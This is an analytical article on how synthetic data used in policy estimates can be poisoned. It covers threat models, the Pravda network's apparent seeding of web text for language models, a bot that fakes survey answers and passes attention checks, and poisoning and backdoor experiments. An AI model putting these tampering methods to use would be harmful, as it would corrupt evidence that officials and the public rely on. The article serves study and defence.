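# Adversarial contamination of synthetic training data used in policy analysis

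## What synthetic data are and how they reach a policy decision

Synthetic data are artificial records, texts or images that a model or algorithm produces to replace or supplement collected data. Statistical agencies make them so that outsiders can study tax returns or census answers without seeing any real person's entry. Researchers make them when real cases are few. Legislatures can end up relying on calculations that use these artificial records, such as estimates of what a tax cut would cost or how many people a training program puts into work. Adversarial contamination means that someone deliberately corrupts the data, at any point from their production to their use in the calculation, so that the calculation gives a wrong answer.

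A *generator* is a statistical or machine-learning model that learns from real data, called the *source data*, to produce synthetic data. A *downstream model* is a model trained on the synthetic data. The *policy estimate* is the number used in the policy decision.

### The kinds in use

Most synthetic data in official statistics are microdata, which are files with one row per person, household or firm. *Safely Expanding Research Access to Administrative Tax Data*, a 2018 plan by Burman, Engler and colleagues for opening US tax records to research, distinguishes partially from fully synthetic files. In a partially synthetic file, the agency replaces only the sensitive values, those that an intruder could match with another database. In a fully synthetic file, every value comes from the generator and no row belongs to a real person. A false value in the source data can pass unchanged into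 a partially synthetic file through the columns that the agency left alone, but it can affect a fully synthetic file only through what the generator learned from it.

A synthetic population is an artificial version of every household in a town or country. Analysts can use it to simulate commuting, an epidemic or a new benefit rule. The US Census Bureau plans something similar for 2027. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that the bureau's test products for the 2030 census will include a simulated version of the internal census file, so that outside researchers can compare protected statistics with unprotected ones.

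Agencies also use synthetic values to fill gaps. They impute answers to questions that respondents skipped, or add artificial records for a group too small for a model to learn about. Most of the dataset is still real, and a user may never notice the synthetic values. The newest kind of synthetic data is text from language models, including answers from simulated respondents (models prompted to answer a survey as a given sort of person would). The source data are whatever the developer trained the model on, and the agency usually cannot inspect them.

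### From real records to artificial ones

This invented example will return in later sections. A job-training program had 10,000 applicants, with one record for each. A lottery gave half of the applicants a place, and a year later the agency recorded who had work.

| Invented data | Employed | Not employed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Not trained | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
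| Total | 5,500 | 4,500 | 10,000 |

The totals at the edges show how each variable is distributed by itself (its marginal distribution). Half of the applicants had training, and 55% had work. The four inner cells show how the two variables are distributed together (their joint distribution), and the policy estimate comes from these cells. Among the trained, 60% had work, compared with 50% of the rest, so the program's estimated effect is 10 percentage points.

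If 2,750 people in each group had work instead, every total in the table would stay the same, but the effect would be zero. An analyst who compared only the totals could not tell the two files apart.

A generator for this file has to estimate three numbers: the share of applicants with training (50%), the employment rate among them (60%) and the rate among the others (50%). To draw a new record, it picks "trained" or "not trained" with equal probability, then picks an employment status using that group's employment rate. Ten thousand draws make a file of the same size in which no row describes an actual applicant. Because the draws are random, the cells will differ slightly from the originals, and the effect in the synthetic file will vary around 10 percentage points with a standard deviation of about one point. A cruder generator that drew the two columns independently would reproduce both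 marginal distributions but show almost no program effect.

With more variables the procedure is the same, only longer. Any joint distribution equals a chain of conditional ones:

f(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ) = f(x₁) · f(x₂ | x₁) · … · f(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

The generator draws the first variable, then the second given the first, then the third given both, and so on to the end of the row. Errors in early variables carry over to later ones. Some neural-network generators learn all the columns together instead, but they also have to reproduce how the columns vary with one another.

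### One pipeline, from tax records to a tax model

For decades the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) released a public-use file, a sample of individual tax returns with names removed and values altered. The Tax Policy Center (a joint venture of the Urban Institute and the Brookings Institution), the American Enterprise Institute and the National Bureau of Economic Research built tax models on it. As outside databases grew, the IRS had to distort the file more and more to keep anyone from recognizing a taxpayer. In the 2012 edition it merged 1,155 returns with extreme values into four rows. Merging preserves totals and averages, but it can cause errors in any model that is sensitive to very high incomes.

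The Urban Institute, the Tax Policy Center and the IRS therefore set out to build a fully synthetic replacement. They began with a pilot covering people who filed no return for 2012 and apparently did not need to. *A Synthetic Supplemental Public-Use File of Low-Income Information Return Data* (Bowen, Bryant and colleagues, 2020) describes the pilot in enough detail to follow each step.

The source records are information returns, the forms that employers, banks and the Social Security Administration send to the IRS to report what they paid to whom. The team took everyone whose Social Security number ended in one of ten four-digit combinations, about one person in a thousand. It then dropped late filers, foreign residents, people who had died and people with large amounts on certain items, which left about 26,000 people.

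The generator then set aside the people with zeros in all 17 tax variables, who needed only a sex and an age. For everyone else, it drew sex in the proportions of the source data (51% female), age given sex, Social Security benefits given both, and then the other kinds of income and payment, starting with those most strongly correlated with benefits. It drew every variable after sex using a decision tree, which split the source records into groups by yes-or-no questions about the variables already drawn. At each split, the tree used the question that made people within each group most alike in the variable to be drawn, and it stopped before any group fell below 50 people. The generator found the new artificial person's group and picked a value from it at random. It then replaced any nonzero amount with a draw from a bell curve around that amount, wider where records were sparse, so that it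 did not simply copy a real person's figure.

The released file then goes into a microsimulation model, which computes each row's tax under current law and under a proposed law, multiplies each amount by the number of people the row represents, and adds up the results. The difference between the two totals is the policy estimate. In a one-in-a-thousand sample, a $100 error in one row's tax moves the national total by about $100,000. The Tax Policy Center's model, as Johnson and Bowen describe it in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, estimates how current and proposed policies change federal revenue and how the tax burden falls across income groups.

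For the pilot, Bowen and colleagues could not use the real tax code, since nonfilers owe no income tax beyond what payers withhold. They wrote a simplified code that treated every person as single, allowed no credits and no standard or itemized deductions, and set a personal exemption of only $500. They ran it on both the synthetic and the confidential files. In each income group, the two files gave similar results for the number of people, the mean tax and the total tax. This is good evidence, from real policy records, that the route can work, but it comes from a simple population under an artificial tax. The regular file must also represent capital gains, business losses and a small number of people with enormous incomes.

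The regular file is late. On its *SOI Tax Stats* page, the IRS says that the old public-use files for 2012 to 2015 are no longer available and that a synthetic one will follow "in the next few months". According to an unofficial copy of the IRS's *SOI Tax Stats upcoming data releases*, the agency once planned to release both the regular file and a new nonfiler file on November 21, 2025. Neither is on the IRS schedule for July to September 2026.

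### What an analyst may conclude from such a file

Bowen and colleagues compared the pilot file with its source, and the results show fairly well where the file is reliable. Single variables match. On a test of the largest gap between two distributions, only age and interest income failed, and both passed once the team undid the top-coding of age and the rounding of interest. A classifier trying to tell synthetic rows from real ones did not do significantly better than chance (p = 0.26). That result is weaker than it looks because the classifier used each variable by itself, without interactions. Two files with the same averages but different relationships between the variables would also have passed.

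Three other comparisons look at relationships between variables. Correlations between pairs of variables were nearly the same in both files, apart from those involving dividends, tax-exempt interest and long-term capital gains, which few nonfilers have. The simplified tax gave similar totals. The files differed more in a regression of wages on all the other variables. The coefficient on tax withholding was 5.6 in the real data and 5.1 in the synthetic data, and the coefficient on pensions was −0.2 in the real data and −0.1 in the synthetic data. Bowen and colleagues point out that such gaps seem larger than they are because the confidence intervals are so narrow. That seems fair for withholding, but the synthetic coefficient for pensions is about half the real one, so analysis of a reform that depended on that relationship would need a better source.

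So an analyst may use the file to estimate totals, averages and distributions over broad groups, and to develop a model before running it on confidential data. She may not use it to infer anything about a particular person. She should not draw strong conclusions from a rare combination of incomes, because Bowen and colleagues warn that the synthesizer can create combinations that the real data lack. A million synthetic nonfilers drawn from 26,000 real ones contain no more information than the 26,000. A single year's file cannot by itself show how people would respond to a new tax.

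For conclusions that need more than this, the project's solution is a validation server, which runs an analyst's code on the confidential data and returns only privacy-protected results. *Protecting Privacy and Expanding Access in a Modern Administrative Tax Data System* describes the server and the synthetic file as two parts of one design.

The limits also apply outside the United States. Bowen and colleagues note that Gillian Raab, Beata Nowok and Chris Dibben, who worked on synthetic versions of the UK Longitudinal Series, found it impractical to measure even the privacy risk of such complex files. The tax project's generator is a customized version of synthpop, a software package by Nowok and colleagues.

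### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

The US government has since indirectly narrowed the role of synthetic data in its official statistics. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), order DAO 216-26, took effect on June 4. It requires the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to protect what they publish chiefly by coarsening (rounding, grouping or giving ranges), allows them to suppress figures as a last resort, and bans "noise infusion" for any statistical product.

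The order does not use the term "synthetic data". It defines noise infusion as a method that modifies a dataset by "adding random values, or noise, to certain entries". That definition fits an income figure with a random amount added, but it is a much weaker fit for a file in which a generator has created every row. From the text alone, one could argue either way about whether the definition covers such a file.

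The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), a notice of August 17, lists synthetic data and record swapping as forms of noise infusion that the order no longer allows. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, describes exceptions in DS025, the Bureau's internal guideline of July 31. Staff may still use synthetic data for imputation, small-area modeling, simulation and developing code that will run on a validation server. They may not use synthesis as the final layer of protection on a published product. The guideline gives the example of replacing sensitive attributes in the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly household survey. The Bureau of Economic Analysis is under the same order, but the Census Bureau's interpretation does not cover it.

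The order does not apply to products that the Census Bureau has already published, or to working papers and conference papers that carry a disclaimer, so some synthetic work falls outside it. In *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey*, Bureau researchers Freiman, Totty and Dajani present a fully synthetic prototype of the survey that they built, and they state that the views are their own. The prototype is for developing analyses that would then go through validation. The synthetic tax file is also outside the order, because the IRS belongs to the Treasury.

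The order will still affect tax estimates. Johnson and Bowen explain that even the models at the Treasury and in Congress, which run on confidential returns, take economic and demographic details from public Census files, and those files will now become less detailed. They suggested synthetic data with a validation step as a substitute, "if permitted", but the Bureau now mostly doesn't permit synthetic data in published Census products. The changeover has also caused delays. According to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*, the first survey results for 2025 came out at the end of October 2026, about six weeks late, and the next batch had no release date.

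As a side effect, the order will reduce the number of synthetic files that outsiders can examine for tampering, at least at the Census Bureau. Synthetic values will remain inside imputations and small-area models, where the public sees only a finished table and has no synthetic file to test.

### Poisoning, and the faults that resemble it

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns. A policy pipeline can involve training twice, once when the generator learns from the source data and again when a downstream model learns from the generator's output, and an attacker can target either stage. In the invented program, someone might mark 250 employed trainees as jobless and 250 jobless people from the other group as employed. That changes 5% of the records but none of the totals in the table, and any generator that learns from the file will produce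 data in which the program has no effect. Unlike a downstream model, a tax calculator applies fixed rules and learns nothing. Altering the synthetic file just before it goes into the calculator is therefore not poisoning, strictly speaking, though it leads to the same wrong revenue figure.

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. If the agency in the example trained a model to predict which applicants will find work, a backdoor could make the model give sensible predictions for nearly everyone but a very favorable one for any application containing a particular code. The model's average accuracy would still look fine. Unlike an ordinary poisoning attack, which changes the estimate itself, a backdoor can leave the estimate unchanged until someone presents the trigger.

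Synthetic data can be wrong in many ways without an attacker. The pension coefficient that shrank from −0.2 to −0.1 is an example of generator error, which comes from random draws and an imperfect fit. Bias comes from how the source data were produced. If few poor households answer a survey, the synthetic households will be too rich even if the generator reproduces the survey data perfectly. Nobody introduces either error to change a particular policy estimate, though bias can shift an estimate in one direction as consistently as an attacker would.

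Model collapse is the decline of models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Suppose one person in 10,000 has some rare kind of income, and a perfectly accurate generator draws 10,000 new records. The chance that none of them has that income is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. In that case, a second generator trained only on the synthetic file will have no examples of that income to learn from, and later generations will not recover it unless someone adds real data. Rare cases disappear first, which narrows the distribution. The tax project goes from real records to a synthetic file only once, so collapse does not threaten it unless someone trains a new generator on the released file.

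The size of an error does not show whether it was deliberate. A ten-point effect can vanish from a synthetic file because a saboteur removed it or because a careless programmer sampled each column separately. Comparing the file with its source would reveal the programmer's mistake, because the source still contains the effect. The comparison would miss the sabotage if the saboteur had altered the source first, since all the checks on the pilot tax file assume the source data are correct.

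## Who could tamper with the data, and at which step

To judge the risk of tampering, a defender has to work out who can reach the data at each step. Defenders do this with a threat model, a written list of who could alter the data, what access and knowledge they would need, what result they might want, and who could notice.

A list of possible attackers should start from the decision the data will inform. Suppose the ministry in the invented job-training program will renew funding if the estimated effect is at least 8 percentage points. The estimate from untampered data is 10, so an opponent of the program only has to lower it by a little more than 2 points. Changing one trainee's record from employed to jobless lowers the employment rate among the trained by 1/5,000, or 0.02 points. Just over 100 such changes, about 1% of the file, would reverse the decision. How hard they are to make depends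 on which step the attacker can reach.

### The owner, the provider and the recipient

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data*, describe three parties. The owner holds the real records and may not share them. The provider is an outside company the owner may hire to run the generator. The recipient gets the synthetic file and either publishes it or trains models on it. Earlier security research mostly treated the recipient as the potential attacker, who might try to work out private facts about real people. Liu and colleagues consider attacks by the owner, the provider or an intruder in their systems. The owner and provider already have access to the real data, and an intruder gains it by breaking in.

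An attacker can alter records before generation or supply the wrong ones, such as an outdated extract or a group of people that does not match the intended population. During generation, the attacker can choose a generator too simple for the data or stop its training early. After generation, the attacker can rescale or blur the finished values. Liu and colleagues tried all of these on tabular records and found that weakening the generator did much less damage than altering the data, but was also less noticeable.

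The recipient would struggle to detect any of this tampering, because the usual tests of synthetic data measure how closely it resembles the real data, which the recipient cannot see. The attacker may not know which checks the recipient will run, but does know that the recipient cannot make this comparison.

In policy work, the data owner deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because the ministry that runs a training program often also keeps the records used to evaluate it. If a dishonest provider tampers with the synthetic data, an analyst can use a validation server to rerun her estimate on the confidential records and compare the results. This check won't reveal tampering by the owner, because the records on the server are the ones the owner altered.

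### Respondents, contributors, analysts and sponsors

Survey respondents and program applicants can tamper with the data earlier than anyone else, but each controls very little of it. In the invented program, a trainee who lies about having a job moves the estimate by 0.02 points, so an opponent would have to recruit more than 100 of them. That protection disappears if one person can answer many times under different names, as in an online survey with weak identity checks.

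Contributors to public datasets are in a similar position. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, last revised in March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology warns that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training (NIST, 2025). It also describes "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker supplies the examples but someone else assigns the labels. An applicant has this kind of partial control when she writes her own application but the agency records whether she later found work.

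Analysts and sponsors who want a particular answer may be able to get it without altering anything. Random draws alone typically shift the effect in each synthetic version of the invented file by about a point. If a sponsor who favors the program has 20 files drawn and releases the one with the largest effect, that file will show an effect of about 12 points on average. Every row in it is a random draw, and outsiders cannot tell that 19 other files existed unless someone fixed the generator's random seed beforehand. NIST lists tampering with the random number generator under control of the source code, but a sponsor who only picks among runs does not need that control.

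Producers can also misuse synthetic data to make a dataset look better than it is. In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) describe one form of this, "diversity-washing", in which artificial cases are added so that a dataset appears to represent a group it still represents poorly. Their example, an evaluation of facial recognition that used synthetic faces, is a reason for caution but doesn't show how common such misuse is.

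The same thing can happen with records. Suppose the invented program had only 40 rural applicants, half of them trained. With employment rates of 60% and 50%, the standard error of the estimated effect for this group is about 16 points, so the data are almost useless for estimating it. If the agency adds 960 synthetic rural applicants and an analyst treats all 1,000 as real, the calculated standard error falls to about 3 points. The synthetic records add no information, but the agency can now announce a precise finding for rural areas. Someone who does this knowingly is deceiving the public, even though the generator works as designed.

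### What the attacker wants

NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of learning at which they happen. It lists attacks on predictive and generative AI separately. A policy pipeline can contain both kinds of AI, but the poisoning attacks below have the same codes in both lists.

Some attackers want to make the data useless. NIST calls this an availability attack (NISTAML.013 when the means is poisoned data). It degrades a model's overall performance, and monitoring ordinary accuracy measures usually reveals it. The simplest method, swapping labels at random, may require changing a large share of the data. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker with this aim, who can tamper with up to half of the data and tries to push the synthetic distribution as far as possible from the real one. They reason that general damage is his best choice because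 he cannot control what the recipient will do with the file. In policy analysis, that assumption often underestimates the attacker. If the evaluation plan is published, he can learn months ahead which outcome the analyst will compare between which groups.

An attacker who reads the plan can target one policy estimate and leave the rest of the file unchanged. NIST's term for this kind of attack is an integrity violation, and its closest category is targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024), which changes a model's predictions for a few chosen cases. NIST also describes subpopulation poisoning, which affects everyone who shares certain features, works on tabular data and requires little knowledge of the model. It calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against", though researchers have tested most of them only on images.

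Neither description quite fits a policy estimate, which is an average or a difference between averages. Someone can move it by 2 points while hardly changing the prediction for any individual. Accuracy measures are also less help here. An agency that predicts who will find work can count its mistakes a year later, but it can never observe whether a trained person would have found work without the training. It therefore cannot check directly whether the estimated effect was wrong.

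The third aim is a backdoor (NISTAML.023). According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the cases given to the finished model. The attacker has to plant the link between trigger and result in the training data, then get the trigger into a real case. Only people who can do both, or who work with someone who can, could carry out the attack. A backdoor therefore matters most where a model handles individual cases, as in screening applicants or choosing whom to audit. If an analyst computes a single estimate once, the attacker may never have a chance to use the backdoor.

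### The steps in order

The table assumes an attacker who wants to move one estimate, and notes what a backdoor would add.

| Step | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker must know | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | A place among the respondents or contributors, or many false identities | The questions, and which answers move the estimate | Field staff who call people back; an agency with a second record of the same fact |
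| Source data | Permission to change the database, through a job or a break-in | Which columns feed the estimate; nothing about the generator | The owner, if it keeps logs and older copies |
| Generator training | Control of the code, settings or random seed | How the settings affect the relationship in question | The owner, by comparing output with source |
| Synthetic output | Permission to change the file before or during its release | The planned analysis | The owner, or anyone with an untouched copy |
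| Downstream training | The recipient's files or code, or outside data that the recipient adds | The model's inputs; for a backdoor, also a way to present the trigger later | The recipient, who can inspect everything used at this step |

NIST calls an attacker with full knowledge of the system "white-box", one with little or none "black-box", and one in between "gray-box". Statistical agencies bring attackers closer to full knowledge by publishing their methods. The published description of the synthetic tax file, for instance, includes the order in which its generator draws the variables and the smallest group it allows. Outside researchers need that information to judge the file, so secrecy would be a poor defense, and a threat model should assume that the attacker has read the documentation.

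Getting access to the data is usually harder than learning enough about the analysis to tamper with it. In the invented program, a clerk who can edit the database could change 100 records in a few minutes, and he would need to know only that the analyst will compare employment between the two groups.

The provider can tamper even more directly, because the generator for this file contains only three numbers. Lowering the employment rate among the trained from 60% to 58% cuts the expected effect to 8 points without changing any record. The owner could find the gap by comparing the result with the source, but the provider could attribute it to chance, since about 2% of honest files would come out that low. The owner could test that explanation by asking for 25 files. The average of 25 honest files varies by only about 0.2 points, so a gap of 2 points would be practically impossible by chance.

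### The Pravda network

The source data for synthetic text and simulated respondents are largely web pages, which almost anyone can write. The Pravda network, for example, is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, reports that the French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of these sites in February 2024, and that later investigators counted over 3.6 million articles for that year. The model's developers filtered the network out of their training data.

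The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, named the suspected tactic "LLM grooming". In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the group's researchers claimed only a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat the material.

Such pages can reach a chatbot's answer if the chatbot finds them in a web search while answering or if the developer trained the model on them. For a synthetic data generator, only training on them counts as data poisoning, and most published figures concern search.

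In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim. Some of these were also among the 8% that cited a Pravda site, usually with a caution that the claim was unverified or disputed. Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions that serious news outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were using whatever sources they could find when better ones were missing. They criticized NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting claims that a chatbot had flagged as false together with claims it had repeated. Their own test was small and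 in English only.

Later figures fit the explanation about gaps in coverage. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) concentrated on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. This does not contradict the 5% figure, because the Index deliberately chose subjects with such gaps.

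Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that a NATO research center examined 31,739 answers about elections in Latvia and Sweden. In Latvia, 34.6% of the answers in Russian cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 4% of those in Latvian. Only 44 of the 4,531 citations of hostile sources led to the Pravda network. Long-established outlets such as Sputnik and the Russian foreign ministry's site accounted for far more.

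The evidence on training is thinner. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the network in Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many developers take their training text. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The later figure equals 0.002% of a single monthly crawl of some 2 billion pages. Even that small share could matter, since one experiment needed only 250 documents to corrupt a language model.

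It is unknown whether any model learned from these pages. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, tested a large open model from Meta by giving it the openings of articles and checking whether it could complete them. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. It completed a false story about biological laboratories almost word for word. The story came from the Russian state broadcaster RT, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. So state propaganda has entered at least one model's training data, but archiving does not guarantee that it will. DFRLab's statement that Pravda content will "almost certainly" skew future models is a forecast.

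State media text in a language model's training data does not come from policy records, but it matters to an agency that uses the model to write survey answers or case descriptions, most of all in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media of all kinds make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. A simulated respondent in such a language may repeat a government's views even if no one has attacked the model.

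### AI-written answers in surveys

Fabricated survey answers are closer to policy analysis, because agencies and researchers build synthetic populations from surveys. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that answers questionnaires with a language model, keeps to an invented personality and remembers its earlier replies. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials, and it could shift the result of a poll when instructed to. This is strong evidence that the usual checks can fail, but the study did not measure how many such programs are answering real surveys.

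In a 2025 study by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of the participants surveyed on a popular research platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. They were more likely trying to save effort than to change a policy. The effect on a generator could still be serious, because model-written answers resemble one another more than human ones do, and a generator that learns from them will produce a population with too little disagreement.

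### The record of real cases

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, presents four representative cases. In 2016, users quickly taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to misbehave. In a 2018 study, researchers altered data on warfarin, a blood thinner, and misdirected a model that sets doses. Work on Wikipedia and the image collection LAION in 2023 showed how small changes to public sources can get into training data. The fourth case is the Pravda network. None of the four is a confirmed case of poisoned synthetic data changing a public decision, but they are not a complete record of incidents.

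*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship by mistake after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The paper uses the episode to illustrate the danger of mixing secret intelligence with open sources. The episode shows that officials will act on an AI system's output, but it is not evidence of poisoning.

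The lack of a known case is reassuring only to the extent that attacks would be detected and published. As a hypothetical example, if ten attacks had succeeded and each had a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be about 0.1%. Crude attacks that ruin a dataset are closer to the 50% case because accuracy measures tend to expose them, so the lack of published cases is fair evidence that they have not been common. An insider who moved one estimate by 2 points would have a chance of exposure closer to 5%, or lower. Few people have looked for such attacks, and Liu and colleagues found almost no earlier research on deliberate damage by the owners and providers of synthetic data.

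## Corrupting survey and administrative records

If outsiders see only synthetic data, a clerk who edits 100 records in an agency's database can change their policy estimates only if the generator learns the false pattern and reproduces it in the artificial records. Researchers have tested attacks that spoil a whole file on generators of tabular records. They seem to have tested attacks on a single relationship between variables only on image generators, so applying those results to policy data requires a further inference.

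### General damage

Liu and colleagues, who set out the roles of owner, provider and recipient, also ran experiments on three datasets that machine-learning researchers often use. Adult holds about 48,000 records from a US census survey and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Law holds 50,000 records of law students, with the result of their first attempt at the bar exam. Loan holds 21,000 records of bank customers, with a label for personal loans. These tables about people resemble an agency's records much more closely than the images in most poisoning research do.

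The team trained three generators on each file. CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce artificial rows and one to distinguish them from real rows. TVAE learns to compress a row into a short code and rebuild the row from that code, then makes new rows from random codes. The third, a normalizing flow, turns random numbers from a bell curve into rows through a chain of reversible steps.

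To measure the damage, the team trained three classifiers on the synthetic records and tested their accuracy on real records that had not been used to train the generator. They also measured how much the synthetic data differed from the real data. One measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

They altered the source data mainly by label flipping and feature removal. Label flipping reverses the answer in a share of the records, so that a high earner is recorded as a low earner. For feature removal, they ranked the columns by how much each helped predict the answer, kept the top 50%, 30% or 10%, and discarded or blanked the rest. They also weakened the generators and tampered with the finished output. The table gives percentage changes from the untampered case, averaged over the three files and three generators.

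| Tampering | Logistic regression accuracy | Random forest accuracy | Neural network accuracy | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of labels flipped | −1.3% | −4.7% | −2.9% | +388% |
| 30% of labels flipped | −2.1% | −9.4% | −4.3% | +284% |
| 50% of labels flipped | −43.2% | −41.0% | −44.0% | +295% |
| Top 50% of columns kept | −24.6% | −21.5% | −23.0% | +430% |
| Top 30% of columns kept | −2.0% | −6.4% | −2.8% | +650% |
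| Top 10% of columns kept | −2.0% | −11.8% | −8.9% | +2,927% |
| Source replaced with random numbers | −23.8% | −8.6% | −55.5% | +1,335% |
| Simpler generator | −2.1% | −1.2% | −1.4% | +7% |
| 10 rounds of training instead of 100 | −1.1% | −1.6% | −1.6% | +100% |
| Large random noise added to the output | −41.3% | −0.8% | −2.2% | +1,079% |
| Numbers in the output doubled | −18.2% | −1.2% | −1.6% | +856% |

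Flipping 30% of the labels did little harm, while flipping 50% destroyed the classifiers. A short calculation explains the cliff, assuming that the flips are random. Suppose that a share p of people with certain characteristics earn more than $50,000, and someone flips a share r of all labels. In the altered file, the share of high earners among those people is

p′ = r + (1 − 2r)p

As long as r is below one half, p′ is above one half exactly when p is. A classifier that guesses the more common answer for each kind of person will therefore make the same guesses as before. At r = 1/2, p′ equals one half for everybody and the labels contain no information. The neural network's loss of 44% fits this, since it would take a classifier from nearly 90% accuracy to about chance.

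The same formula shows why a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to the harm to a policy estimate. Random flipping multiplies the difference between any two groups by 1 − 2r. In the invented job-training program of the earlier sections, 60% of the trained and 50% of the others had work. Flipping 10% of the outcomes changes these rates to 58% and 50%, so the estimated effect falls by a fifth, from 10 points to 8, even though the same attack lowered accuracy by less than 5% in the experiments. With 30% flipped, the effect falls to 4 points. Random flipping is still an inefficient way to attack this estimate, because altering about 100 well-chosen records would do as much as altering 1,000 at random.

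The accuracy results reported by Liu and colleagues do not support their claim that "even small perturbations can substantially reduce downstream predictive performance". When they altered 10% of the records, the smallest share they tested and about 4,800 people in the Adult dataset, the classifiers lost between 1.3% and 4.7% of their accuracy. They report an average loss of 17% for the neural network under label flipping, but this is the mean of 2.87%, 4.34% and 44.03%, and most of it comes from flipping half the labels. They cite a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), for losses of 20% to 50% in ordinary machine learning when an attacker tampers with 10% to 50% of the data. The losses they measured themselves from flipping 10% or 30% of the labels were far below that range.

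The claim looks stronger for the distance between the synthetic and real data, which rose by hundreds of percent even when Liu and colleagues flipped only 10% of the labels. But they published only percentage changes. If the distance was 0.01 without the attack, a rise of 388% would bring it to about 0.05, which might still be small. The distance also did not increase further when they flipped more labels, so an agency could not use it to judge how bad an attack was.

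Liu and colleagues describe feature removal as most damaging when only 10% of the columns are kept. That was true for distance, but all three classifiers lost much more accuracy when half of the columns remained. They report no margins of error and no separate results for each file or generator, so this pattern could be a real effect or the result of a few badly trained generators.

A downstream model can also keep a respectable accuracy score after losing the relationships that a policy analyst needs. The random forest's accuracy fell by only 8.6% when the source data consisted of random numbers, which contained no information about the people in the file. Most of its remaining accuracy probably came from guessing the most common answer.

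### Attacks on regressions and estimated effects

Policy analysts use regressions, which predict amounts such as incomes or costs, more often than classifiers. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, and used data on health care, loans and house prices. The attacker adds false records whose values all lie within the normal range, and chooses both the characteristics and the outcome in each record to do as much harm as possible. The attacks multiplied the model's mean squared error by up to 155.7. In the warfarin case from the previous section, the poisoned model's doses for 75% of patients differed from the correct model's by an average of 93%. For a tenth of those patients, the difference was 359%.

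These losses are far larger than those in Liu and colleagues' experiments, probably for two reasons. The attacker picked the worst possible records instead of flipping labels at random. Linear regression also squares each error, so a record twice as far from the line adds four times as much to the total that the model minimizes. One false record can move an estimate much further when the outcome is an amount, such as income, than when it is yes or no. Among 5,000 trainees, one false employment status moves the employment rate by 0.02 percentage points, while one false income of $1 million moves average income by about $200.

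Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defense, TRIM, which repeatedly fits the model and leaves out the records that fit worst. It kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's. Later work tested stronger attacks. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) presents a new attack on four kinds of linear regression and a defense that builds on TRIM, and tests them on housing, loan, health care and bike-sharing data. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) extends the research to nonlinear models and 26 datasets, and assumes that the attacker does not know the model. TRIM's success against the 2018 attacks therefore does not guarantee that it will work against newer ones.

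The 2018 experiments added false records directly to the regression's training data, rather than through a generator, to ruin its predictions in general. An opponent of a program would rather change its estimated effect. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (Kim, 2026) studies this kind of attack for programs whose participants were not chosen by lottery. The estimator it examines, augmented inverse-probability weighting, uses one model to predict who takes part and another to predict each person's outcome. It then gives extra weight to people whose participation was unlikely. If a participant had a 5% chance of taking part, the gap between her actual and predicted outcome counts 1/0.05 = 20 times.

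An attacker can exploit that weight by adding a few believable records of unlikely participants with bad outcomes. In Kim's simulated example, two sites contribute data and the true effect is positive. Each site can add at most three records, and each contributor at most two. Two added records made the estimated effect negative when the analyst kept her existing fitted models. When she refitted them with the added records, it took four records to make the estimate negative.

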